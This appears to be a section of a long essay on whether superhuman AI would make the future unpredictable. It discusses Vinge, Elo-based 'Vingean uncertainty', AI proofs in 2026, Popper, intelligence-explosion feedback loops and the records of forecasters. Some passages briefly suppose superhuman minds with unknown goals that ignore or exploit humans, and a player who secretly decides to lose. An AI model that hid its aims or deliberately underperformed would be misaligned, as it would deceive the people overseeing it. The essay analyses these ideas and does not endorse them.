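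Vinge answered Hanson with a list of reasons for his intuition that superhuman minds would be unknowable, but admitted that several depended on assumptions about what superhumanity would be like, particularly analogies with computer networks. Later in the discussion he wrote that people's natural flexibility had been enough to cope with earlier changes, but that the coming one would very likely be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee, or a goldfish, and a human. This restates his position without adding a reason for it.

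Vinge's more level-headed alternative drew on the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who described the mind as a society of many simpler agents. Vinge imagined a superhuman mind with extraordinary intuition, made up of a society vastly more complicated than ours, though the decision-making agent at the top might be no deeper than a person. Sullivan replied that this had already happened. No single person fully understands a Boeing 747, and a chief executive makes decisions that rest on more thinking than any one person could do. If companies count as superhuman minds, people have lived among them for a long time, and investors forecast their sales fairly well without knowing how to make their products.

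Picturing a superhuman mind as a top agent that receives reports from agents below it makes the mind much easier to imagine, but its decisions only a little easier to predict. A forecaster who knew exactly how the top agent thinks would still not know what the agents below had reported to it. Similarly, strong chess players often see a good move without working it out, and a beginner can't predict which move they will see just from knowing that they are human.

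The programmer Hal Finney argued that the animal comparison supports the opposite conclusion. In a message to the mailing list in September 1998, he wrote that insects probably don't understand anything, so it makes little sense to ask whether they understand us. But evolution has given them something that works like a model of the world, and one can ask whether it correctly predicts the few facts about humans that it covers. It often does. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people, some of whom want to catch them. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have thrived around humans. Finney concluded that people might predict some simple things about superhuman minds while having no idea of the full power of their thoughts.

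Insects' ability to predict some of what much smarter animals will do is good evidence that a large gap in intelligence doesn't rule out all prediction. It is less reassuring about long-range forecasting. A butterfly's model covers only the next few seconds, so it can't anticipate that a farmer will plough up the meadow in spring. These models also evolved through the deaths of enormous numbers of insects, whereas people would have no such history with the first superhuman minds. A smarter creature can also use the simpler one's model against it. Cockroach bait works because the cockroach correctly recognizes the food but can't detect the poison.

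### Knowing the winner without knowing the moves

As people become more confident that a chess program plays well, they become less able to predict its next move but more certain that it will win. AI theorists use the term "Vingean uncertainty" for being unsure what a smarter agent will do while being fairly sure what its actions will achieve.

The rating system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess puts numbers on this. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, that player's expected score is

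E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Equal players have d = 0 and an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 400 points gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, and a lead of 800 points gives about 0.99. The formula does not refer to particular moves. Suppose the stronger player has 20 legal moves and a spectator who has no idea which is best gives each a probability of 5 percent. Under the scoring rule used earlier for population forecasts, the spectator's penalty on that move is 4.3 bits. If the lead is 800 points and there are no draws, the same spectator can forecast the winner with an average penalty of 0.08 bits, compared with 1 bit for someone who has no idea who will win.

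A thought experiment helps explain how a spectator can know so little about each of Deep Blue's moves and so much about where they lead. In it, a program called RandomBlue picks its moves at random, using exactly the probabilities that the spectator gave to Deep Blue's moves. In any position, the spectator's forecast of the next move is the same for both programs. Yet a spectator who played them would expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. The difference comes from knowing that Deep Blue selects moves because they help it win. If Deep Blue makes a bizarre move, it is therefore sensible to conclude that it has found something good, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

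Confidence that a stronger player will win has to come from evidence about skill, which in chess means the results of many earlier games. Deep Blue's 1997 match against Kasparov would not have justified much confidence on its own. Deep Blue won by 3½ points to 2½, the score that Elo's formula gives for a lead of only about 58 rating points. Nobody has a comparable record of results for minds that do not exist yet.

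The forecast also depends on knowing what the player wants. A superb player who has secretly decided to lose will lose almost every game, so someone who knows a player's skill but not their goal can tell that an extreme result is likely, but not whether it will be a win or a loss. Chess players nearly always want to win, but nobody knows what future superhuman minds will want, and a mind's makers may be wrong about it. Even a known goal can be hard to turn into a forecast. Nick Bostrom pointed out that someone who knew the future would contain as much pleasure as possible might still be unable to work out what physical arrangement of the universe achieves that.

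Chess has fixed rules, so Deep Blue could choose only among legal moves, but people and companies often do things that nobody had thought of as options. The laws of physics limit everyone, though people do not know everything those laws permit.

Rivalry between such minds also makes prediction harder. If Deep Blue plays an identical copy of itself, the difference in skill, d, is zero, and a spectator who knows everything about both programs' skill still cannot predict the winner. Vinge imagined the world after the singularity as a network with billions of nodes, many with superhuman power. Where such minds have conflicting aims and similar strength, knowing how intelligent they are does not help predict which will get its way. It helps most when one mind, or a group with the same aim, is far stronger than everything that opposes it.

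A chess game ends with an agreed result, which is what the players care about, but human affairs have no such end point. People who ask about them usually want to know what will happen to humans, who might matter little to the goals of the superhuman minds in charge. Someone who is sure that Deep Blue will win still doesn't know whether a particular pawn will survive. If the pawn doesn't affect the result, Deep Blue's skill doesn't help predict what will happen to it. Forecasts of human affairs therefore need an extra premise, either that superhuman minds care about people or that their other aims affect people predictably. One proposal is to start from intermediate aims, such as gathering resources, that would serve almost any goal.

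### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics has nearly all the features that make chess outcomes forecastable. The goal is a proof, the rules of logic are fixed, and a computer can check whether an attempt has succeeded. In 2026, AI systems also became better than people at some of the hardest problems in mathematics, so the field is the best available test of what happens to human foresight and understanding when AI surpasses people under these conditions.

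On October 26, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. An internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in six papers dated December 4. According to the website GeekRadar, the papers construct spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but never smoothly. The main result has a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. To trust such a result, a person has to check that the formal statement matches the question mathematicians meant to ask, but doesn't have to follow the argument.

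Mathematicians can know that something is true without knowing why. In September, 25 Fields Medal winners, including Terence Tao, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems but objected to companies using famous problems as a benchmark, because solving them had only ever been a proxy for the real goal, understanding. Similarly, the program committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, wrote in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee now requires a video in which an author explains the work.

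Before AI, the person who found a proof usually understood it. Now a proof can be found without that understanding, which is good evidence for the mild form of Vinge's claim, that progress would become harder to understand. It is much weaker evidence that people are unable to understand the results. The STOC committee would hardly ask authors to explain their papers if it thought that no human could. In November, a committee of five outside experts accepted the Yang–Mills proof but complained, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, that it did not properly credit the earlier human work it rests on. People who can trace a proof back to their colleagues' work are not in the position of the goldfish. So far the trouble looks more like what Vinge called weak superhumanity, with results coming faster than people can digest them.

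Predicting AI's results in mathematics resembles predicting a strong chess player's games. Somebody who was confident that AI would soon settle the smooth Poincaré conjecture could have been right without knowing a line of the argument. But knowing how skilled the AI was would not have told them whether the conjecture was true, which a topologist whose work depended on the answer needed to know.

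People could have guessed one pattern in the AI results from human mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the LessWrong writer djbinder sorted solutions to the 300 most-discussed open problems by type. Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results over the past decade. A forecaster who assumed that AI would produce about the same mix as people would have been roughly right, even without being able to produce any of the proofs.

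These cases support a limited version of the third premise. People cannot reliably predict the particular inventions, arguments and plans of a mind much better than theirs at producing them, and may be slow to understand them afterwards. They can sometimes predict the results, provided they know what the mind is trying to do and what obstacles it faces. The systems of 2026 are only a weak test of the premise's strong version, because they answered questions people had asked, in terms people had defined, and a much more capable mind might do neither.

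Vinge's favorite image for the singularity, the black hole, allows for limited prediction. In his Lightspeed interview, he recalled that the comparison had seemed good because a black hole gives out only "a few types of information". In the standard theory, these are its mass, electric charge and spin. Astronomers can calculate the orbits of the stars around a black hole without knowing anything about the individual objects that fell in.

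## New knowledge and the speed of change

Two arguments against long-range forecasting would still apply even if people could fully understand superhuman minds. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can foresee the course of history, because it depends on discoveries that nobody has made yet. The other argument is that forecasts go out of date sooner when the world changes faster, whatever the cause.

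### Popper's argument

Popper was attacking historicism, his name for the belief that history follows laws from which people can work out where it is heading. His main example was Marx's prediction that capitalism would give way to socialism. In his 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper wrote that his earlier arguments had shown historicism to be a poor method without refuting it, but that he had since found a refutation. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, lists its steps:

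1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. So historicism, which aims at such a theory, collapses.

Popper defended step 2 by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* illustrates this with the internet, since anybody who clearly understood in 1957 how it would work would already have made the discovery. McDonough's example is Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation from the population growth and farming of his day. Malthus could not allow for farming methods invented later, and his forecast failed.

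Popper admitted that his remark was not a proof. He published one in *The Open Universe* in 1982, arguing that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can use scientific methods to predict its own future results. If a machine could list today every result it will reach in the coming year, it would already have those results, so they would not be future results. The biologist John Maynard Smith, who reviewed the book in the London Review of Books, found it reasonable that no calculator can predict its own future with certainty.

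That result is narrow, because it allows forecasts that are only probable and applies only to predictors that predict themselves. A teacher can say fairly accurately what a pupil will know next year, because the teacher already knows it. Humanity has no teacher who already knows what it will discover, so the limit applies to our own future discoveries. It would also apply to superhuman minds, which might understand events that baffle us but could not list their own future discoveries in advance.

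Step 3 is also stronger than the first two steps support, since something can strongly influence history without deciding all of it. Popper recognized this in the same preface, writing that the argument rules out predicting historical developments only so far as the growth of knowledge may affect them. He also allowed for conditional forecasts, such as an economist's forecast of a tax cut's effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he thought long-term unconditional forecasts were possible only for systems that are isolated, stationary and recurrent. Astronomers can predict eclipses because the solar system is nearly such a system, but modern society is not.

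### Foreseeing a discovery without making it

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that step 2 depends on a definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later but do not know now, then nobody has it now. A professor could truthfully tell a class that they cannot know the answers to any exam questions whose answers they don't know, but that would not show that the exam contains such questions. The article accepts that unexpected discoveries will probably keep changing history, but says that the evidence for this comes from the past, not from logic.

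Another objection is that people can sometimes predict an invention without knowing how to build it, as some did with television in the early twentieth century. Computer chips are a more exact example. The number of transistors on Intel's processors doubled about every two years from the early 1970s, and people who extended the trend predicted the power of future chips for decades without knowing which inventions would provide it. Popper would reply that this was a trend and not a law. A trend can stop when the conditions behind it change, so forecasters need to explain it before they can rely on it. This is a good reason for caution, but people who relied on the trend in chips still did much better than they would have by guessing.

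In *The same old historicism, now on AI*, Perone accuses some singularity forecasters, including Ray Kurzweil, of treating exponential trends as scientific laws of history, a habit Popper criticized. Vinge's first premise, that people will create superhuman intelligence, is itself a forecast of future knowledge, so if step 2 rules out all such forecasts, it rules out this premise too. Vinge can keep the premise if people can foresee that a discovery will come without knowing how it will work, but then other forecasters can foresee discoveries in the same way.

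McDonough himself objects that new knowledge does not always change what people do. He imagines a woman who learns from a psychiatrist that a fear of intimacy makes her ruin her relationships, and who then ruins the next one. He uses the example to defend Oswald Spengler, who claimed to sense the destiny of whole cultures, but he does not try to show that anyone can do this. Still, the example supports the more modest claim that some patterns in human behavior survive large increases in knowledge, and that forecasters can use them.

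On the other hand, a forecast is also new knowledge, and publishing it can make it fail. McDonough points out that capitalists could read Marx, learn what was supposed to destroy them, and change their practices in time.

The physicist David Deutsch turned Popper's argument into a rule for forecasters in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). Deutsch calls a conclusion about the future a prediction if it follows from a good explanation, and a prophecy if it claims to know what nobody can know yet. He recalls hearing in the early 1970s that color television would die out because the red required europium, a rare element. The estimate of the europium supply may have been sound, but the forecast also assumed, without saying so, that nobody would invent another kind of screen, and that assumption was prophecy.

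A forecast's subject does not determine whether it is a prediction or a prophecy. In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), Deutsch argued that even the distant future of the sun depends on what people learn, since they might one day be able to alter it. An astronomer can predict what the sun will do if nobody interferes, but leaving out that condition makes the forecast a prophecy about human knowledge.

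Deutsch also thought that prophecy tends towards pessimism, because people's existing knowledge lets them foresee problems but not the solutions. Malthus is a good example. But new knowledge also creates dangers that earlier forecasters left out, such as nuclear weapons, so some forecasts are too optimistic.

If Popper is right, long-range forecasts of anything that depends heavily on new discoveries already fail, and superhuman minds would not make them any worse. A singularity could still make forecasting harder in two ways. First, it could make more of human affairs depend on discoveries. For example, a forecast of how many people over 60 will be alive in thirty years now depends mostly on people already born and on death rates that change slowly. It would depend on a discovery if superhuman minds might learn to stop aging. Second, a singularity could bring discoveries sooner, so more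 of them would arrive before any given date.

### How a speed-up would shorten the horizon

If forecasts become less accurate with the amount of change rather than the number of years, faster change shortens the prediction horizon. For example, if forecasts on some subject beat uninformed guesses for ten years at today's pace, they would do so for only one year if change became ten times faster. A forecast ten years ahead would then have to account for as much change as a forecast a century ahead does now. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

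The date of the speed-up also matters. If the horizon is H years at today's pace and change becomes k times faster after s years, where s is less than H, the horizon becomes

s + (H − s)/k.

If forecasts can now reach ten years ahead, and change becomes ten times faster five years from now, forecasts made today would reach only 5.5 years ahead. Forecasts for the next five years would be as good as before, and nearly all the loss would come after that.

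More frequent surprises reduce a forecast's accuracy at any one date by less than they reduce how far ahead people can usefully forecast. If surprises are independent and equally likely to push the outcome up or down, the typical error grows with the square root of their number. Ten times as many surprises in the coming year would make the typical error about 3.2 times as large.

The amount of change only partly determines how quickly forecasts lose accuracy. Intel's processors changed enormously in forty years, but forecasts of their power held up well because the change was steady. Unexpected change ruins forecasts, and a world that changes ten times as fast need not contain ten times as much unexpected change.

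Forecasts of pensions and school places also rely on how old people will be. Somebody who is 30 today will be 40 in ten years, however fast technology moves. Faster technology would disrupt these forecasts only if it changed how people are born, age or die, or how long they work and study.

Speed also depends on the observer. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) asks whether anyone inside an explosion would notice it if everything sped up uniformly. If forecasters thought and worked ten times faster along with everything else, they could still see ahead by what felt like ten years to them, though it would be only one calendar year. The horizon calculation therefore matters to people because they would stay at their ordinary speed while other things sped up. If events sped up tenfold, the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis would take about 31 hours, and its leaders would need as much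 sleep as before.

### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) predict that once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers, it will speed up technological progress tenfold, bringing about a century's worth in a decade. Forethought, the research group that published the paper, asks readers of its summary to imagine everything they would expect by 2125 if progress continued at the average pace of the last hundred years, and then to imagine all of it happening in ten years.

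The argument is mainly about the number of researchers. Forethought estimates that the amount of thinking AI models can do is growing more than twentyfold every year, while the human research workforce grows far more slowly. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the compressed century even if computing power soon stops growing, algorithms improve more slowly than before, and AI never enters a runaway loop of improving its own software. Their claim is therefore more modest than Good's intelligence explosion and harder to refute.

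Feedback loops could make progress even faster. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) describe three loops in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* and expect AI to automate them in the order below. The last two columns give their estimates of the chance that progress would keep accelerating after full automation. These estimates leave out human obstacles such as regulation and conflict.

| Feedback loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | This loop alone | With the loops above it |
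|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Designing better algorithms and training methods | About three months to train a new model | 50% | – |
| Chip technology | Designing better chips | Many months to make enough of them | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | Building and running chip factories | Years to build a factory | 80% | 90% |

Whether a loop accelerates depends on how many times its output doubles when the research effort put into it doubles. For software, the central estimate is 1.2, so one doubling of effort multiplies the output, and with it the supply of AI researchers, by 2^1.2, or about 2.3. The next doubling of effort requires twice as much work, but 2.3 times as many researchers can finish it in 2/2.3, or about 0.87, of the time, and each later step is shorter still. But estimates range from 0.4 to 3.6, and at 0.4 each step takes about 1.5 times as long as the one before. The evidence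 does not settle whether progress would speed up or slow down.

Experts are also divided. In the survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the median AI researcher gave a 20 percent chance that global technological progress would become dramatically faster within two years of machines reaching human level, and an 80 percent chance within thirty years. The answers had barely changed since 2016. Planners could adjust much more easily to a speed-up spread over thirty years than to one that took two.

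### The case against runaway growth

In the 1998 discussion of Vinge's idea, Robin Hanson objected that improvement gets harder as the easy gains run out. Students learn how to learn, but schools teach the most valuable ideas first, so the benefit of more schooling eventually falls. For decades, computers had made engineers much more capable without speeding up progress in chips, because the design problems had also become harder. Hanson added that a one-time gain in intelligence lowers the cost of some kinds of work, so world output jumps but need not grow faster afterwards.

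*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) gives figures that support the point that research problems get harder. In the 1950s, every inflation-adjusted billion dollars of drug research produced more than forty drugs approved by American regulators. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. From 1971 to 2014, research productivity in the chip industry fell by a factor of eighteen, and chips kept improving only because companies spent far more on research.

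The chip figures can support either side. Effort rose eighteenfold, or about 4.2 doublings, over the same 43 years in which the number of transistors doubled about 21 times. That is roughly five doublings of transistors for each doubling of effort. Davidson and colleagues also estimate about five, and treat it as evidence that the chip-technology loop could accelerate. Although ideas were getting harder to find, each doubling of effort still produced far more than one doubling of performance. Better chips did little to increase the number of engineers, so Hanson's engineers did not set off an explosion. If chips can do the engineers' work, better chips mean more researchers, and Hanson's one-time jump can repeat. The figures for drugs are much worse, so a speed-up could be very uneven between fields.

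Thorstad also argues mainly against a stronger claim than the one that matters for forecasting, namely that a long period of accelerating growth will leave machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one model he discusses, from Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad is right that such claims need very strong evidence. But he sets aside weaker economic claims about AI and growth, which he says merit serious consideration. A tenfold speed-up lasting ten years would ruin many long-range forecasts, even if growth then stopped.

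Other critics think growth will level off. Platt (1965) compared technical growth to a colony of bacteria, which doubles repeatedly until it begins to run out of food. Thorstad gives the well-known example of a curve that Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted to world population in 1960, which became infinite on November 13, 2026. When that date passed, a little over eight billion people were alive.

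The physicist Theodore Modis made the strongest version of this claim in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012). He argued that every natural growth process that looks exponential is the early part of a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that levels off at a ceiling. By the time a process has reached 13 percent of its ceiling, the matching exponential is already 15 percent above the logistic curve. Modis took this as roughly the point at which a process begins to affect society seriously, so he expected about a sevenfold increase from there. His historical cases allowed for a fourteenfold increase at most.

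Modis's forecasts can now be checked. He expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to rise from 18 to 33 percent in ten years and then stop rising for some time. By the early 2020s, about two thirds of the world's people were online. Since only about a tenth of the world's people live in the United States and the European Union, use elsewhere was far above 33 percent. He also expected American economic growth to slow progressively from 2013, but the economy grew faster in 2023 and 2024 than in 2013. His criticism of exponential curves held up better. He calculated that the exponential pattern of change would put more milestones in 2025 than in the whole twentieth century, which did not happen.

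Modis was probably right that growth eventually levels off. But an S-curve and an exponential look almost the same early on, so early data are little help in estimating the ceiling. Forecasters can't use the ceiling until growth has begun to slow.

Resistance can keep growth from becoming infinite and still allow an upheaval. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford wrote in 1998 that "a simple resistive term" can remove any singularity, because nothing works perfectly. His remark was about equations as well as the world. For example, a quantity x that starts at 1 and grows at the rate x² becomes infinite after one unit of time. If resistance lowers the rate to x² − 0.001x³, growth stops at 1,000, where the two terms cancel. But x still passes 500 within 1 percent of the time at which it would otherwise have become infinite, so the resistance makes little difference to forecasts of x until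 very late. Benford also thought that most of humanity would take no part and would barely notice if a few people went "beyond view". If so, forecasts about everyone else might still hold, but only if the few left the rest alone.

The philosopher Max More gave a better reason to expect slow change in society. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", in which superhuman minds speed up progress but have to work with people, companies and institutions that move at their own pace. These minds would still need money and cooperation, and would have to wait for the results of experiments. He noted that businesses had used computers for decades before productivity gains began to show, because they first had to reorganize their work. This objection applies even if ideas are easy to find. It weakens as machines take over more of the slow work, as they would in the chip-production loop.

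### What the evidence of 2026 shows

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI is already speeding up research at one leading lab. The group gave this as its main reason for expecting advanced AI sooner. If the estimate is right, the software loop has partly begun.

A lab can hand much of its research to AI and still fall far short of a tenfold speed-up, because the hardest tasks can hold back the rest. Suppose AI did half of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed. Research would be only twice as fast. For a tenfold speed-up, AI would have to do 90 percent of the work. The comparison is rough, because AI can also do work that no person would have had time for, and people lose time checking what it does.

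The estimate also covers only one lab, while More's objection was about everyone else. The lab makes software, runs its experiments on computers, and has staff who know AI unusually well.

Mathematics has already sped up far more than tenfold by one measure. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the LessWrong analysis cited earlier, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. A forecaster in 2025 who extended the old rate would have expected fewer than ten of them to be resolved by 2035. That forecast would have failed within about a year, so the forecasting horizon did collapse in this field. But companies chose these problems because they were famous, and mathematicians need no factories, clinical trials or votes in parliament to get a result. More's obstacles are smallest in mathematics, so its speedup is weak evidence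 of how soon people will live or govern themselves differently.

If AI spreads through research in this way, forecasts that depend on research alone should fail first, and those that depend on slow institutions should last longer. This difference would complicate planning, even the kind Popper recommended because he thought history unpredictable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wanted governments to pursue one specific goal at a time, watch for unintended harm and correct it. This approach doesn't need long-range forecasts, but it needs results to arrive while they are still useful. Suppose a government redesigned its schools at the start of a compressed century. The first five-year-olds to enter them would be fifteen when it ended, and the government would only then be learning how well the schools had prepared them for conditions that no longer existed.

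## How far ahead forecasts of human affairs reach already

A singularity can ruin long-range forecasts only if some of them work now. Evidence on whether any do is scarce, because anyone who wants to test a 25-year forecast must either wait 25 years or find an old one that is clear enough to check.

### Why old forecasts are hard to score

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser, then a researcher at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, reported that he could learn little from the old forecasts he found. Many were too vague to judge. In 1964, for example, forecasters expected "reliable" weather forecasts to come into use between 1972 and 1988, but did not say how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Other forecasts were precise, but nobody had kept the records needed to check them. Few forecasters gave probabilities, so a reader cannot tell how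 confident they were. They also had little reason to try hard. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, the people who ran and funded even the best-known exercises never checked the results.

Most old forecasts also lack a baseline, meaning a simple method applied to the same questions for comparison. Without one, a high score may only mean that the questions were easy. For example, anyone can correctly predict that the world will still have more than five billion people in ten years.

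For a few slow-moving quantities, a reader can work out a simple baseline to compare with the forecast. One forecast in Muehlhauser's collection, from 1980, put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, up from 4.1 billion in 1975. The actual figure was a little over 6.1 billion, so the forecast was 3 or 4 percent too high. Assuming no change would have given a figure a third too low, and assuming that growth would continue at the early-1970s rate of nearly 2 percent a year would have given about 6.6 billion, or 8 percent too high. The forecast was therefore more accurate than either simple method, twenty years ahead. A 1972 forecast that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000 was also close to the measured figure of about 370.

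Population changes slowly, and about half the people alive in 2000 were already alive in 1975. Elections are harder to forecast, and Muehlhauser thought that probably nobody could do better than chance at predicting which party would hold a majority two elections ahead. Even a good population forecast leaves out most of what planners want to know. Someone who foresaw 6.1 billion people in 2000 might still have expected nearly 300 million of them to live in the Soviet Union.

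### Twenty-five years of bombs and borders

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected political forecasts from experts in the 1980s and 1990s. He wrote that their accuracy declined toward chance by five years out, though people often cite his work for the stronger claim that expert forecasts are worthless after that. When Muehlhauser looked up the scores, he found a smaller decline than he had assumed. Those results covered few forecasts longer than five years. The 25-year forecasts came due in 2022.

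Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997. Some specialized in the subject, and the others were well-educated people from other fields. In both years, the forecasters gave the probability that each of 21 countries or other candidates would declare itself a nuclear power, and prove it with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast 40 possible changes to national borders, through secession, force or negotiation. They spent about a minute on each country.

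The researchers used the Brier score, which is (f − x)², where f is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 90 percent forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. Their baseline gave every country on the list the same probability, the share of cases in which a change occurred. This was a demanding comparison because nobody in 1988 or 1997 could have known that share.

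| Average Brier score | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: baseline | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: baseline | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

After 25 years, the nuclear specialists' error was half that of the baseline. On average, they had given a 72 percent chance to the countries that went nuclear and 9 percent to those that did not. Specialists in border disputes did no better than the other forecasters on borders. Both groups had about a third less error than the baseline at five and ten years, but only about an eighth less at 25. These scores suggest that the prediction horizon for borders is somewhere beyond 25 years, and that the horizon for nuclear weapons is probably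 further off.

Tetlock and colleagues fitted curves to the scores to project them further ahead. They estimated that just after 50 years, the border forecasts would be no better than answering 50 percent to every question, while the nuclear specialists would still do better than that after a century. But answering 50 percent is a very weak strategy when events are rare. It always scores 0.25, whereas someone who said in 1988 and 1997 that no country would acquire nuclear weapons would have scored a better 0.12 over 25 years. The projections therefore show little about when forecasters would stop beating a sensible guess.

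The study also depends on few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea went nuclear, and India had already exploded a device in 1974. The researchers admit that they chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance of succeeding, and that they found skill in a calm period of history. The study refutes the claim that nobody can forecast politics 25 years ahead, but it does not show that people usually can.

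In 1997, the nuclear specialists gave a 5 percent chance of nuclear war within ten years, and the other forecasters gave 13 percent. No war came, so the specialists scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, their average error on the subject would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. Good forecasters can build an excellent record by dismissing a rare upheaval, and keep it until the upheaval happens. Their record since 1997 comes from a calm period, so it gives no assurance that they would see a singularity coming.

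Small chances also add up. If an event has an independent chance f of happening in each period, the chance that it happens at least once in T periods is 1 − (1 − f)^T. A 1 percent chance each year becomes 63 percent over a century, and a 10 percent chance every five years becomes 41 percent over 25 years. Tetlock's forecasters gave higher probabilities for longer periods, but when they started at 10 percent or more, the increase was usually too small. A planner who makes the same mistake will trust a century-long forecast too much, even in a world without superhuman minds.

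### Conflicting grades for the futurists

Futurists make bolder forecasts than political scientists, and assessments of their records conflict. In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, reported in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* on a project he had commissioned from the consultancy Arb Research. Arb searched the nonfiction of three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, for predictions about technology at least thirty years ahead. Karnofsky chose these writers because readers knew them for entertaining fiction rather than accuracy, and picking people famous for being right would have biased the result.

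Asimov was right 44 percent of the time, Clarke 47 percent and Heinlein 32 percent, not counting ambiguous cases. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars, and that people would use telephone screens to study documents and read books. He wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. On the predictions graders thought most difficult, Asimov got 10 of 21 right and Clarke 14 of 24, but Heinlein got only 1 of 17. Karnofsky concluded that the three writers together were mediocre but not hopeless. He had a stake in the answer, because he was arguing at the time that people should take forecasts of transformative AI seriously.

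If every ambiguous case and near miss counts as a failure, the three hit rates fall to 35, 40 and 28 percent. Critics also objected that Arb's graders gave credit for statements that something "may well" happen, which no event could have disproved. Graders disagree more about the inventor Ray Kurzweil. His admirers have credited him with 86 percent accuracy. In the assessments that Karnofsky cites, Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 were right about as often as wrong, and his predictions for 2019 were wrong nearly three times as often as right. A harsher grader in 2022 accepted four of 59 predictions, or 7 percent. Because the graders used different lists and standards, averaging their results would not give a true figure.

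Confidence matters as much as the hit rate. A 2002 review found that about 45 percent of the forecasts in *The Year 2000*, a famous 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, were accurate. Muehlhauser read Kahn and Wiener as being 90 to 95 percent confident. Under the penalty of −log₂ p bits used earlier for population forecasts, someone who is 90 percent confident and right 45 percent of the time pays

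0.45 × 0.152 + 0.55 × 3.322 ≈ 1.90 bits

on average. Someone who gave each forecast an even chance would have paid 1 bit. Karnofsky is right that a surprising prediction with a 45 percent chance of coming true can be very useful, but only to readers who know that the chance is 45 percent.

We can't tell from these gradings how far ahead futurists could forecast, because nobody recorded what an ordinary informed person expected at the time. The gradings do show that some people foresaw particular technologies thirty or more years ahead. But a reader in 1964 had no good way to tell that Asimov would be right about telephone screens and wrong about hovering cars.

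### How forecasts of AI have fared

Forecasts about AI matter twice here. They show how well people foresee a fast-moving technology, and they indicate how close Vinge's limit might be.

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 people. Some were superforecasters, who had outstanding records on short-range questions, and others were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. These 38 covered AI benchmarks, renewable energy, carbon capture, and biological and nuclear weapons, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts did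 about equally well overall.

Both groups underestimated how much AI would improve over the next three years. One question asked when an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2035. It happened in July 2025. The experts had given it an 8.6 percent chance of happening by then, and the superforecasters 2.3 percent.

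In the tournament, the median expert gave a 6 percent chance that humanity would die out by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1 percent. The two groups argued for months and still disagreed. They have been about equally accurate on short-range questions so far, so their records give an outsider little reason to prefer one estimate to the other.

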